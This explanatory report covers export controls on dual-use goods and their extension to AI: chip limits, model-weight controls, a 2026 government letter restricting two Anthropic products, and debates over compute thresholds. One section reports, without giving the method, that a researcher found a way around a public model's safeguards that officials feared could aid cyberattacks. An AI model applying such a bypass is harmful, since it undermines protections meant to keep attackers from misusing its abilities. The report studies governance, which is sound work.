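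EU legislators also chose a catch-all for cyber-surveillance equipment, which governments can use against dissidents as well as criminals. The European Commission had proposed a list of controlled surveillance items. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *Revised EU Dual-Use Regulation to Enter into Force*, the final text omitted the list and relied on a new clause for unlisted items.

### Iraq and the rules of 1991

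The United States introduced its first catch-all control, for nuclear uses, in the early 1980s. Nilsson explains that American officials had one of the world's broadest control systems but could not stop weapons programmes from buying common goods that did not need a licence.

As the Cold War ended, the government removed controls on many goods, and the number of individual licences it processed fell from 175,000 in 1980 to under 13,000 in 1999. But before and during the Gulf War, it discovered that Iraq was using low-level dual-use goods to make chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Adding all such goods to the list would have reversed much of the decontrol, while a rule based on the buyer's purpose allowed ordinary trade in them to continue.

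President Bush's administration announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative on 13 December 1990 and published the main rules on 13 March 1991 (Bush 1991, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). The initiative required licences for exports that might contribute to missiles or to chemical or biological weapons, and penalised Americans who knowingly helped such programmes. The White House (1991) cited Saddam Hussein's use of chemical weapons against his own citizens and of Scud missiles against civilians. The chemical and biological catch-all at first covered only certain destinations, until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Amendments Affecting the Country Scope of the Chemical/Biological End-User/End-Use Controls* (2005) extended it worldwide.

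The administration also lengthened the lists. The GAO, Congress's audit office, reported that in March 1991 the administration began requiring export licences worldwide for 50 chemicals that could be used to make poison gas, and that in May the other members of the Australia Group, an association of supplier countries, agreed to do the same by the end of the year.

Gaps in the lists were only part of the problem with Iraq. The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control examined 771 licences, covering $1.5 billion of exports to Iraq, that the Commerce Department approved between 1985 and 1990. US intelligence officials knew that some of the buyers were working on nuclear weapons and missiles, and the department approved some sales without consulting the other departments it was supposed to ask. A catch-all would have made little difference in those cases, because the exports already needed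 a licence and officials wrongly approved them.

Stewart, who has studied nuclear trade controls after the Cold War, argues that Iraq prompted improvements but that they were too limited in scope. Governments prioritised extending the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely and favoured voluntary measures over universal, treaty-based trade rules. A catch-all control in one country has little effect if the buyer can order the same item from another country.

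### One export, step by step

If an American company receives an order for laboratory freezers from a distributor abroad, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR* directs it to establish five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does.

The company first classifies the freezers. It can do this itself or ask the bureau, but it is responsible for the result either way. If no entry on the Commerce Control List fits, the freezers are "EAR99", the label for items that are subject to the regulations but unlisted. Nilsson put the share of American exports in this category at over 95%. The company can then skip the country chart. If the list were the only control, it could ship the freezers to almost any country not under embargo.

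The company still has to check the buyer. The government publishes the names of people who have lost their export privileges, and an Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive some or all American goods. If the distributor is on neither list, the company then considers how the freezers will be used. The distributor says that a hospital will store vaccines in them, but a weapons programme could use them to store pathogens.

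Under the bureau's guidance, the company has no general duty to "go behind" this claim unless there are "red flags." The guidance's examples include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, a buyer who declines routine installation, and a freight company named as the final destination. If the distributor gave a freight company's address and would not identify the hospital, the exporter would have to ask more questions. It could not avoid this duty by telling its sales staff never to discuss how customers will use the freezers, because the bureau calls that self-blinding and usually treats it as an aggravating factor.

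The company could go ahead with the sale if it received a good explanation. Otherwise it should drop the sale or apply for a licence, because going ahead could later count as knowledge. Officials would refuse the licence if they judged that the freezers would contribute materially to a chemical or biological weapon. In 2004 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed protecting exporters from liability if they followed such steps. It also proposed deleting the statement that the guidance "does not change or interpret the EAR". That statement was still there in May 2026, so an exporter cannot treat the guidance as a guarantee against liability.

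Suppose the company has done everything properly and noticed nothing, but American intelligence agencies know that the hospital does not exist. The bureau can inform the company, in what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, that this sale needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that the freezers will go to a weapons programme. According to Nilsson, the process began because exporters complained that they did not know which users and uses worried the government.

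The Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration has to give or direct the notice. If it is oral, a signed letter follows within two working days. The duty begins with the notice, even if the freezers are already at sea. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* (2024) forbids the exporter to proceed with a shipment in transit until it has a licence. An exporter that receives no letter must still obey the ordinary rule on knowledge.

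The letter makes up for the procedure's greatest weakness, that the exporter sees only what the customer shows it. But the letter works only if the government knows about the sale, and an exporter of unlisted goods usually has no reason to mention it.

### Poisons outside the schedules

Chlorine is on none of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, although armies have used it as a weapon since 1915. Cities use it to treat drinking water, and factories use it to make plastics. According to *What is a chemical weapon?*, an article on the arms-control blog The Trench, chlorine becomes a chemical weapon when someone releases it deliberately to cause harm, whether in warfare, terrorism or any other attack. Such an attack is illegal even though chlorine is not on the schedules. In January 2023, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped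 two cylinders of chlorine on the town of Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people.

The treaty's criteria do not really explain why chlorine is missing from its schedules. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces the criteria for Schedule 3, which include past use as a weapon and production in large commercial quantities for permitted purposes. Chlorine meets both, as does phosgene, another industrial gas used in the First World War, which is on Schedule 3. But states only have to take the criteria into account, and scheduling chlorine would have subjected a very large and mostly harmless industry to declarations and inspections. A control list reflects how much monitoring states are willing to accept as well as how dangerous each item is.

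Novichok agents, nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed in secret, were absent from the schedules for other reasons. In March 2018 attackers used one in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after handling a discarded bottle of it. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied involvement. In November 2019 member states agreed to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, their first amendment to the schedules, and the change took effect in June 2020.

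The Salisbury attack was already illegal under the general purpose criterion, regardless of which chemicals the schedules listed. Scheduling the agents required states to declare any production and allowed inspectors to check those declarations. This helps little against a government that conceals the whole programme, and publishing an entry also shows potential poisoners which chemical structures work.

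The revised schedules soon proved incomplete. In October 2020 the OPCW reported that samples from the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny, poisoned that August, contained a nerve agent that resembled the newly listed ones but was not on any schedule. Even when a schedule lists families of chemicals, chemists can usually alter a molecule faster than 193 states can amend the list, so only the rule based on purpose covers the new version immediately.

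### A chip designed to fall below the limit

Companies can also redesign a legal product to stay just outside a list. In August 2022 the US government told the chip company Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 processors to China, citing a risk of military use. That October the Bureau of Industry and Security added an entry for such chips to the Commerce Control List. The entry covered only chips that exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation.

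The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 4,992, and it exchanges data at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia therefore made a version for China, the A800, which had the same processing speed but fell outside the entry because it exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. The slower connection mattered most for work spread over many chips, and the A800 was nearly as useful as the A100 for much other work.

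The rules of October 2022 also contained an end-use control on supercomputers in China. A seller could therefore still need a licence if it knew that A800s were going into one, but might not if it knew only that an internet company wanted them for a data centre. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the list entry's condition on data exchange, so that the processing score alone covered the A800, and added a test of performance relative to the chip's area to catch smaller designs.

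Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, to fit the new limits. In April 2025 the US government told the company that the H20 needed a licence too, because of the risk that buyers would use it in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia recorded a charge of about $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

An is-informed letter is much quicker to issue than a new regulation. But this notice also covered other Nvidia chips that matched the H20's memory or connection speed, so it worked much like a private list entry for one company. It did not necessarily bind competitors, and nobody outside the government had a chance to comment beforehand.

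### When the buyer lies

End-use controls have the opposite weakness, since an item's purpose can be hidden even when the item itself is obvious. In April 1990, British customs officers at Teesport seized large steel tubes bound for Iraq. The paperwork described them as petrochemical equipment, but they were barrel sections for an enormous gun.

Governments try to make lying about end use riskier. Under US rules reproduced by CustomsMobile, an exporter applying for a licence for a nuclear use must first obtain a signed statement in which the buyer promises not to use the goods, or copies of them, in prohibited nuclear activities. The Bureau of Industry and Security also prohibits false statements in any export matter it regulates. But American fines do little to deter a foreign weapons programme. Officials can visit the buyer after delivery if the host government cooperates, but they see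 the goods only on the day of the visit.

A list is useful here because the licence requirement does not depend on what the exporter knows or what the buyer claims. If the freezer company had been selling a listed centrifuge, officials would have received the distributor's story about a hospital before shipment and could have compared it with intelligence the company never sees. Officials can still approve the wrong buyer, as they did with the Iraqi licences, but under a catch-all they might never have received the application.

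Lists of names, such as the Entity List, apply a similar remedy to buyers. Once the government has judged an organisation dangerous, exporters no longer have to work out what that organisation intends to do with each purchase. A listed organisation can reappear under a new name, so the bureau's red flags include a new customer that shares senior managers or engineers with a listed one.

### What each instrument presupposes

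An item list needs a measurable property that tracks danger. The wavelength a material absorbs, for example, is easy to measure and stays the same whoever buys the material. The property must also be hard to change without making the product less useful. The A800 entry failed largely because Nvidia could lower the data rate and keep most of the chip's value. Chlorine has no suitable property, since the gas used at waterworks is the same as the gas used in the attack on Douma.

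An end-use control depends on an identifiable buyer or user whose purpose others can discover. The buyer or user need not be honest, because officials can infer a purpose from quantities, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, or from odd behaviour, as when a bakery orders lasers. But if goods pass through several distributors, or if the user has not yet decided what to do with them, there may be nothing for an exporter to discover at the time of sale.

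The American rule on missiles deals with part of this problem by requiring a licence in some cases where the exporter lacks information. For certain countries, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its goods will go into a rocket or drone with a range of at least 300 kilometres. It also needs one if it knows the goods will go into a rocket or drone there but can't determine the craft's range or whether it will carry weapons of mass destruction. The rule still applies only if the exporter knows that the goods are for a rocket or drone, and in which country.

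## Export controls applied to AI models

The US government first tried to control AI models by putting them on a list of export-controlled items. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security added an entry for model weights, 4E091, to the Commerce Control List. The entry was part of the bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which also created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips.

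### A list entry for model weights

The Diffusion Rule's entry 4E091 covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had used more than 10^26 operations. A developer would generally have needed a licence to send the weights abroad. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes the requirement as covering any end user in any destination, subject to exceptions. Biden's executive order had the same compute threshold, but it only required developers to report.

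The rule understandably exempted weights that a developer had already published, since a licence requirement can do little about a file that anyone can download. But this meant that the rule could treat two equally capable models differently, and that a developer could avoid it by publishing its weights. Anderljung and colleagues regard publication as irreversible, so the exemption applied to the models that would be hardest to control later.

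Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, told his officials not to enforce it while the bureau prepared to rescind it. The bureau published a separate warning about end uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The bureau considered it a red flag for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence if a supplier provided advanced chips to a data centre business that trained models for companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A foreign company that trained such a model could be added to the Entity List. In practice, the bureau had therefore stopped controlling finished models and was relying on exporters to notice suspicious training.

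The May 2025 announcement ended enforcement of the Diffusion Rule but left its text in the regulations, which caused confusion about an older requirement. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country, even if the company received the chips elsewhere. The Diffusion Rule had moved part of this requirement to a different section of the regulations, so exporters might have assumed that the bureau had stopped enforcing it too. In guidance of 31 May 2026, the bureau explained that it had stopped enforcing only the requirements the Diffusion Rule had added, so the 2023 requirement still applied (National Law Review, 2026). Entry 4E091 was one of the additions, so it remained in the regulations but had no practical effect.

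### The order of 12 June 2026

Twelve days later, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic products, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without relying on that entry. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the general public with safeguards against misuse, including for cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic removed some of those safeguards from Mythos 5 and gave it to a more limited group of customers.

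Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, a government notice to a single company that a particular export needs a licence. According to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, the requirement applied to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". It also covered deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to foreigners inside the United States, so Anthropic needed permission to let its own foreign employees use the restricted models. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

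Press reports traced the order to a warning from Amazon. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), an Amazon researcher had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials. They feared that attackers could use the method for cyberattacks. If the method worked broadly enough, the public could get from Fable 5 roughly what Anthropic offered only to selected customers through Mythos 5.

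Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives a much milder account. The company had received only verbal evidence of one narrow method, and the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that at least one security researcher who saw the work considered it defensive research. He also mentions a single-source report that officials were worried about a China-linked group's access to Mythos, although Anthropic denied that they ever raised this. Much of the information came from people with an interest in the outcome, and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not tell how serious the flaw was.

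Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both products for everyone that evening. Its other models remained available. Checking nationality at login would not have been enough, because many companies build a model into their own software. The National Law Review (2026) warns that an automated tool could send a foreign employee's request to a controlled model without the employee choosing that model. In the running example, the employer might have needed to know the nationality of every recruiter who opened an applicant's file.

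Anthropic complied but called the order disproportionate. Its own teams, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards, and none had found a method that worked broadly. Anthropic does not think any developer can yet make a model completely resistant to such methods. It argued that if one narrow success justified withdrawing a product, frontier developers would have to stop releasing new models. The company still supports a government power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent and set by statute. Its argument is strong if the flaw was as limited as Anthropic claimed, but the letter did not include the details needed to settle that.

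### How access returned

On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick partly lifted the restriction on Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. He exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The partners included American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The licence requirement still applied to Fable 5.

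This makes sense if the government was mainly concerned about who could use the model. A power company's security team might need Mythos 5 to find flaws before an attacker does. The government can identify that team, but not everyone with a Fable 5 account. But it also means the department was now judging deployment context, even though the earlier order had treated the two products alike.

On the same day, at the government's request, another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. An executive order of 2 June had created a voluntary process for cooperation on new models, and the developer described the limited release as a temporary step while that process took shape. The government obtained a similar restriction on access without an export control letter, although the Anthropic case may have made its request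 harder to refuse.

The Commerce Department lifted its controls on both products on 30 June, and access began returning the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Republic World, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*). He said the aims were alignment across the government and American leadership in AI. He used the word "approve" even though Congress has not passed a law requiring approval before a company releases an AI model.

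### The legal grounds and the objections

The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq (2026), identifies two grounds in the June letter. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The second, an end-use provision in section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence use, in countries such as China and Russia.

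Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive abilities give some public support to the government's finding of a risk. The difficulty is the order's scope, which put a Canadian programmer, a Norwegian hospital and a Chinese intelligence agency under the same requirement, whatever they wanted to do. The firm knows of no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreign person regardless of country or end use. A control that broad works like an item list of only two products. The earlier letter to Nvidia about the H20 chip had a similar effect, but it at least cited a particular use.

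The government could answer that its first ground is not tied to particular countries or uses, but that leaves unclear what it was controlling. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter identified no item for which Fable 5 was necessary. The Diffusion Rule had at least specified the weights. But Anthropic's customers never received the weights. They sent requests to a model the company kept under its control and received answers. Even if the bureau had enforced 4E091, its control on exporting weights would not obviously have applied.

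The letter depended on treating access through an API, a connection that lets other software use the model remotely, as a release of controlled technology. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, however, the bureau had said that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export if the provider transferred no technology or source code. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators think the bureau needs more authority. The bill is reasonable evidence of this but not conclusive, since Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

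Legion LegalTech, a California legal software company and Anthropic customer, brought these questions to court on 23 June by suing the government in Washington. The shutdown had cut off its development team in Canada, and Legion argued that it was losing ground to competitors that it could not regain (CNA, *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*). It asked the court to cancel the order, partly because, it argued, the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Legion dropped its claims after the government lifted the controls (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 2026). The court therefore never ruled on whether remote use of a model is an export, and the department could use the same reasoning again.

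Hoefer is more concerned about the procedure. An agency writing a regulation usually publishes a draft and lets companies comment, but a series of letters can gradually acquire the force of a rule without any debate. The letter also gave Anthropic's competitors no clear way to tell whether their own models might be next. The obvious counterargument is that the government may not be able to wait months for a regulation if a dangerous method of misuse is spreading.

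Mayer Brown suggests a more general solution, in which the bureau could work out which technical properties concern it and publish them under 0Y521, a holding category on the control list. Every developer would then know where the limit was. However, the June case shows that such an entry would be much harder to write than one based on chip speed or the wavelength a material absorbs. A test of the underlying model's ability to find software flaws would give the same result for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To distinguish them, the bureau would have to test each complete product, including its filters and monitoring, and repeat the test whenever someone found a new way around them. It would also have to consider the customers, as it did on 26 June.

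### Renting restricted chips abroad

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned to the computing power needed to train and run models. Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced American chips without a licence, but they could apparently rent time on those chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became major importers of AI chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers. The bureau said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

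The bureau released an interim rule on 16 November that took effect three days later. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

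The limit is 12 million points of total processing performance, the same score that the bureau uses for individual chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports a TechCrunch estimate that this is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The limit applies to the speed of the chips a customer can use, while the thresholds in the EU and California apply to the total number of operations in a training run. A customer could therefore stay below the limit and still do a lot of training by running the chips for longer. At the speed in the European Commission's example, about 490 trillion operations a second per chip, 750 H100s would need a little over ten months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and more than eight years to reach 10^26.

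A customer also cannot avoid the limit simply by dividing its work among several sites, because the bureau adds up the capacity of data centres that share work as a single system. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the limit notably low. The Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders would have let companies export more than twice as much computing power without a licence.

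Ordinary end-use controls are weak partly because an exporter usually sees only what its customer chooses to reveal. The rule requires exporters of these chips to find out how the data centre checks its own customers, including who owns or controls them, even if there is no red flag. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the bureau will presume that the exporter knows of a prohibited use. Exporters may also have to look beyond the direct tenant. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule can apply when an acceptable customer rents the chips and then trains models for a restricted company, or provides models to one.

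The other weakness is that a buyer can change its plans after delivery. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later rents more of them than the limit allows to a Chinese company, the bureau treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. Data centres that already served restricted companies above the limit have 90 days from the rule's start date to get a licence to continue.

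The bureau calls this an end-use control, but it depends more on who the customer is than on what the customer does. A Chinese hospital group and a Chinese weapons laboratory would face the same limit. The one exception based on use covers systems that only rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, such as a shop's recommendation system. It does not cover systems that generate new content, and the exporter must report the arrangement. Under a simpler control based on destination, exporters also need a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports.

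The rule has a firmer legal basis than the Anthropic letter in one respect, because it applies to shipments of chips already on the control list. An end-use condition on such a shipment is a familiar kind of export control. The requirement that a foreign data centre get a licence to continue a service, however, is legally doubtful. WilmerHale points out that the bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, and had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed. Legislators were considering including another bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, in the annual defence bill. Lau and colleagues report that the act's updated version would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

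The bureau also claims that part of the restriction is not new, because the 2023 requirement already covered chips exported for a data centre if a Chinese company was the only remote user or used more than half of the computing power. It advised companies that had violated this requirement to report themselves. Many companies had apparently understood the law differently, and the bureau's earlier advice gave them some reason to do so.

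A licence requirement still allows exports that officials approve, so the effect of the new rule will depend heavily on which applications they approve. According to Lau and colleagues, licensing records released in November showed that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then.

The November rule formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including entry 4E091, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms. The regulations now restrict a Chinese company's access to the chips it would need to train a frontier model, but they no longer list a finished model's weights.

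## Whether training compute and tests still identify dangerous models

The AI Diffusion Rule's entry for model weights is gone, but laws in the EU, California, New York, Illinois and South Korea still use a fixed amount of training compute to decide which models need special scrutiny. This works only if most models that could do serious harm are above the threshold and most harmless ones are below it. Developers have since found ways to reach a given level of ability with less compute, so a threshold can miss dangerous models. They are also training many more large models, so it can cover too many ordinary ones. Testing abilities directly would avoid using compute as a proxy, but a model's score depends a good deal on how testers set up the test.

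### Hooker's critique

Many later critics build on Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), which calls the existing thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. At the time, Hooker headed Cohere For AI, part of a company that develops language models, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* presents her argument to policymakers. Cohere might prefer to avoid compute thresholds, but her argument relies mainly on published results that others can check.

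Much of her evidence concerns small models that outperform large ones. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best daily scores among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model, easily beat BLOOM, which has about 22 times as many parameters. These comparisons may exaggerate the problem, because parameter count is only one factor in training compute. Training a small model on a lot of text can take as much computation as training a larger one on little.

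Hooker also argues that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at a given scale, and that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Her clearest example is the 10^23 threshold for biological models in Biden's executive order. xTrimoPGLM used about six times that much compute, yet it and similar models did not seem decidedly riskier than earlier ones. A developer could also easily avoid the threshold by keeping biological sequence data just below half of its training data, and would then face only the much higher general threshold.

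Hooker also found problems with how compute is counted. Two models with the same training compute fall on the same side of the threshold even if only one has had safety training. A company can connect several models so that each works on the output of the one before, and the laws did not specify whether to add up their compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan later made a similar point about combinations of models. Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one reset each year to a percentile of newly released models, and would use an index of several measures instead of compute alone.

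### How quickly better algorithms erode a threshold

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a study of how chips could help enforce AI rules, describes algorithmic progress as the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute. How serious it is depends on the rate. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor g each year, developers can match a 10^25 FLOP model after t years with

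10^25 / g^t FLOP

If the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a model that takes 10^25 floating-point operations today could be matched in three years with about 3.7 × 10^23. If it falls by a factor of 6 each year, about 4.6 × 10^22 would be enough. At the faster rate, a model just above 10^25, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, could be matched by one trained with less than 10^23, the European Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model.

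Estimates of g vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier study that estimated g at about 3 from data on pre-training from 2012 to 2023. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate it at about 6. They work at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, and Google DeepMind funded the study.

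They first placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, on a single scale, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They then described a model's capability, C, as

C = k ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is the gain from additional compute, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. By comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, they estimated k at 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

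Ho and colleagues give a wide range, from 1 to 50, mainly because they are so unsure of k. Using the Llama 2 models alone gives a g of about 4, while using the Llama 3.1 models gives about 20. When they consider only the models with the most efficient algorithms instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rises to 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a simpler method. For each of several capability levels, it identified the models that had reached that level with the least compute so far and measured how quickly the minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was a factor of 16 a year, and the weighted average was about 60. The post forecasts a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

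In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Rohin Shah, one of Ho's co-authors, objected that the method was unreliable. Its results for individual capability levels ranged from about 2× to nearly 30,000×, and he suspected that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, caused the high figures. Shah withdrew that part of his objection after the post's author removed both models and still got 16× and 44×. He still thought the method overestimates progress, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on popular benchmarks. But he himself used the post's data to forecast a fall of about 13× in a year for one level.

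Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the estimates and gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The table applies the main figures to a model trained with 10^25 FLOP.

| Source of estimate | Yearly reduction, g | Compute needed after three years | Time until 10^23 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier study of pre-training, cited by MIRI | 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.2 years |
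| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 1.0 × 10^22 | 2.0 years |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 2.4 × 10^21 | 1.7 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 4.6 × 10^19 | 1.1 years |

The lower rows probably understate how useful thresholds are. The formula treats g as the same for large and small training runs, but some improvements help large runs more. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called an LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If recent improvements follow the same pattern, a developer with a small budget benefits less from them than the formula implies. A model trained with less compute may also match another model's average benchmark score without matching its most dangerous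 skill.

These numbers are too uncertain for a regulator to responsibly use them to schedule yearly reductions in a threshold, but they are fairly consistent in direction. Even if g is 3, a threshold set in 2024 to mark a particular level of danger would be 27 times too high by 2027.

### Computing that a training threshold leaves out

A developer can also improve its best model without a larger training run, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern of earlier GPT models. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a difference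 of about one year of normal progress at the frontier.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler thought that improvements after pre-training were unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" others with far more pre-training compute. A leading developer has since used post-training to produce a better model from a smaller base, which weakens their argument and makes their advice to count only pre-training compute less sensible. The EU's count, which includes post-training, fits current methods better.

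The EU's count still excludes inference, the computation used to run a finished model. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that this omission could make training thresholds entirely ineffective. A reasoning model can spend more computation on a problem by working through more steps or trying more solutions. Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would therefore gain about 2.8 orders of magnitude and perform roughly like a model trained with 10^27. It would still legally count as a 10^24 model, below both the EU and the California thresholds.

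With many methods, more inference stops improving results after a certain point, although Ord notes that developers have been raising this limit quickly. More inference also raises the cost of each use, and it helps most with long tasks or those whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. Finding a flaw in software is often such a task, because an attacker can run an exploit to see whether it works. In the running example, a criminal could spend very little on most requests to the model and a great deal on one attempt to break into a valuable network.

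A legislator could add inference compute to the total, but the capability trigger would then depend on use, because the same model would be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. Ord points out that thresholds are meant to regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". As a compromise, he suggests covering every model above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and models above a lower figure, perhaps 10^24, if post-training has taught them to benefit from high inference. The duty would stay with the developer, but regulators would have to decide how much benefit is enough to trigger the lower threshold.

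### Distillation and other loopholes

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine distillation along with three other methods that could keep a capable model below a threshold:

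| Method | How it saves training compute | Proposed correction |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation and similar reuse of models | A new model learns from an existing one | Allow for a saving of up to about tenfold |
| Fine-tuning | The developer trains an existing model further | Count it under the American threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
| Model expansion | The developer enlarges a trained model instead of starting again | Allow for a saving of 20% to 76% |
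| Extra inference | The developer moves spending from training to use | Include it, since 100 to 1,000 times more inference can replace about 100 times more training |

A regulator applying the proposed correction for distillation might treat a student model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP as if it had used 2 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold. The figures are rough, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that they come from experiments not designed to measure such savings in compute. Their estimate for inference is close to Ord's rule, but the two are not fully independent, because Ord relies partly on earlier work by Villalobos.

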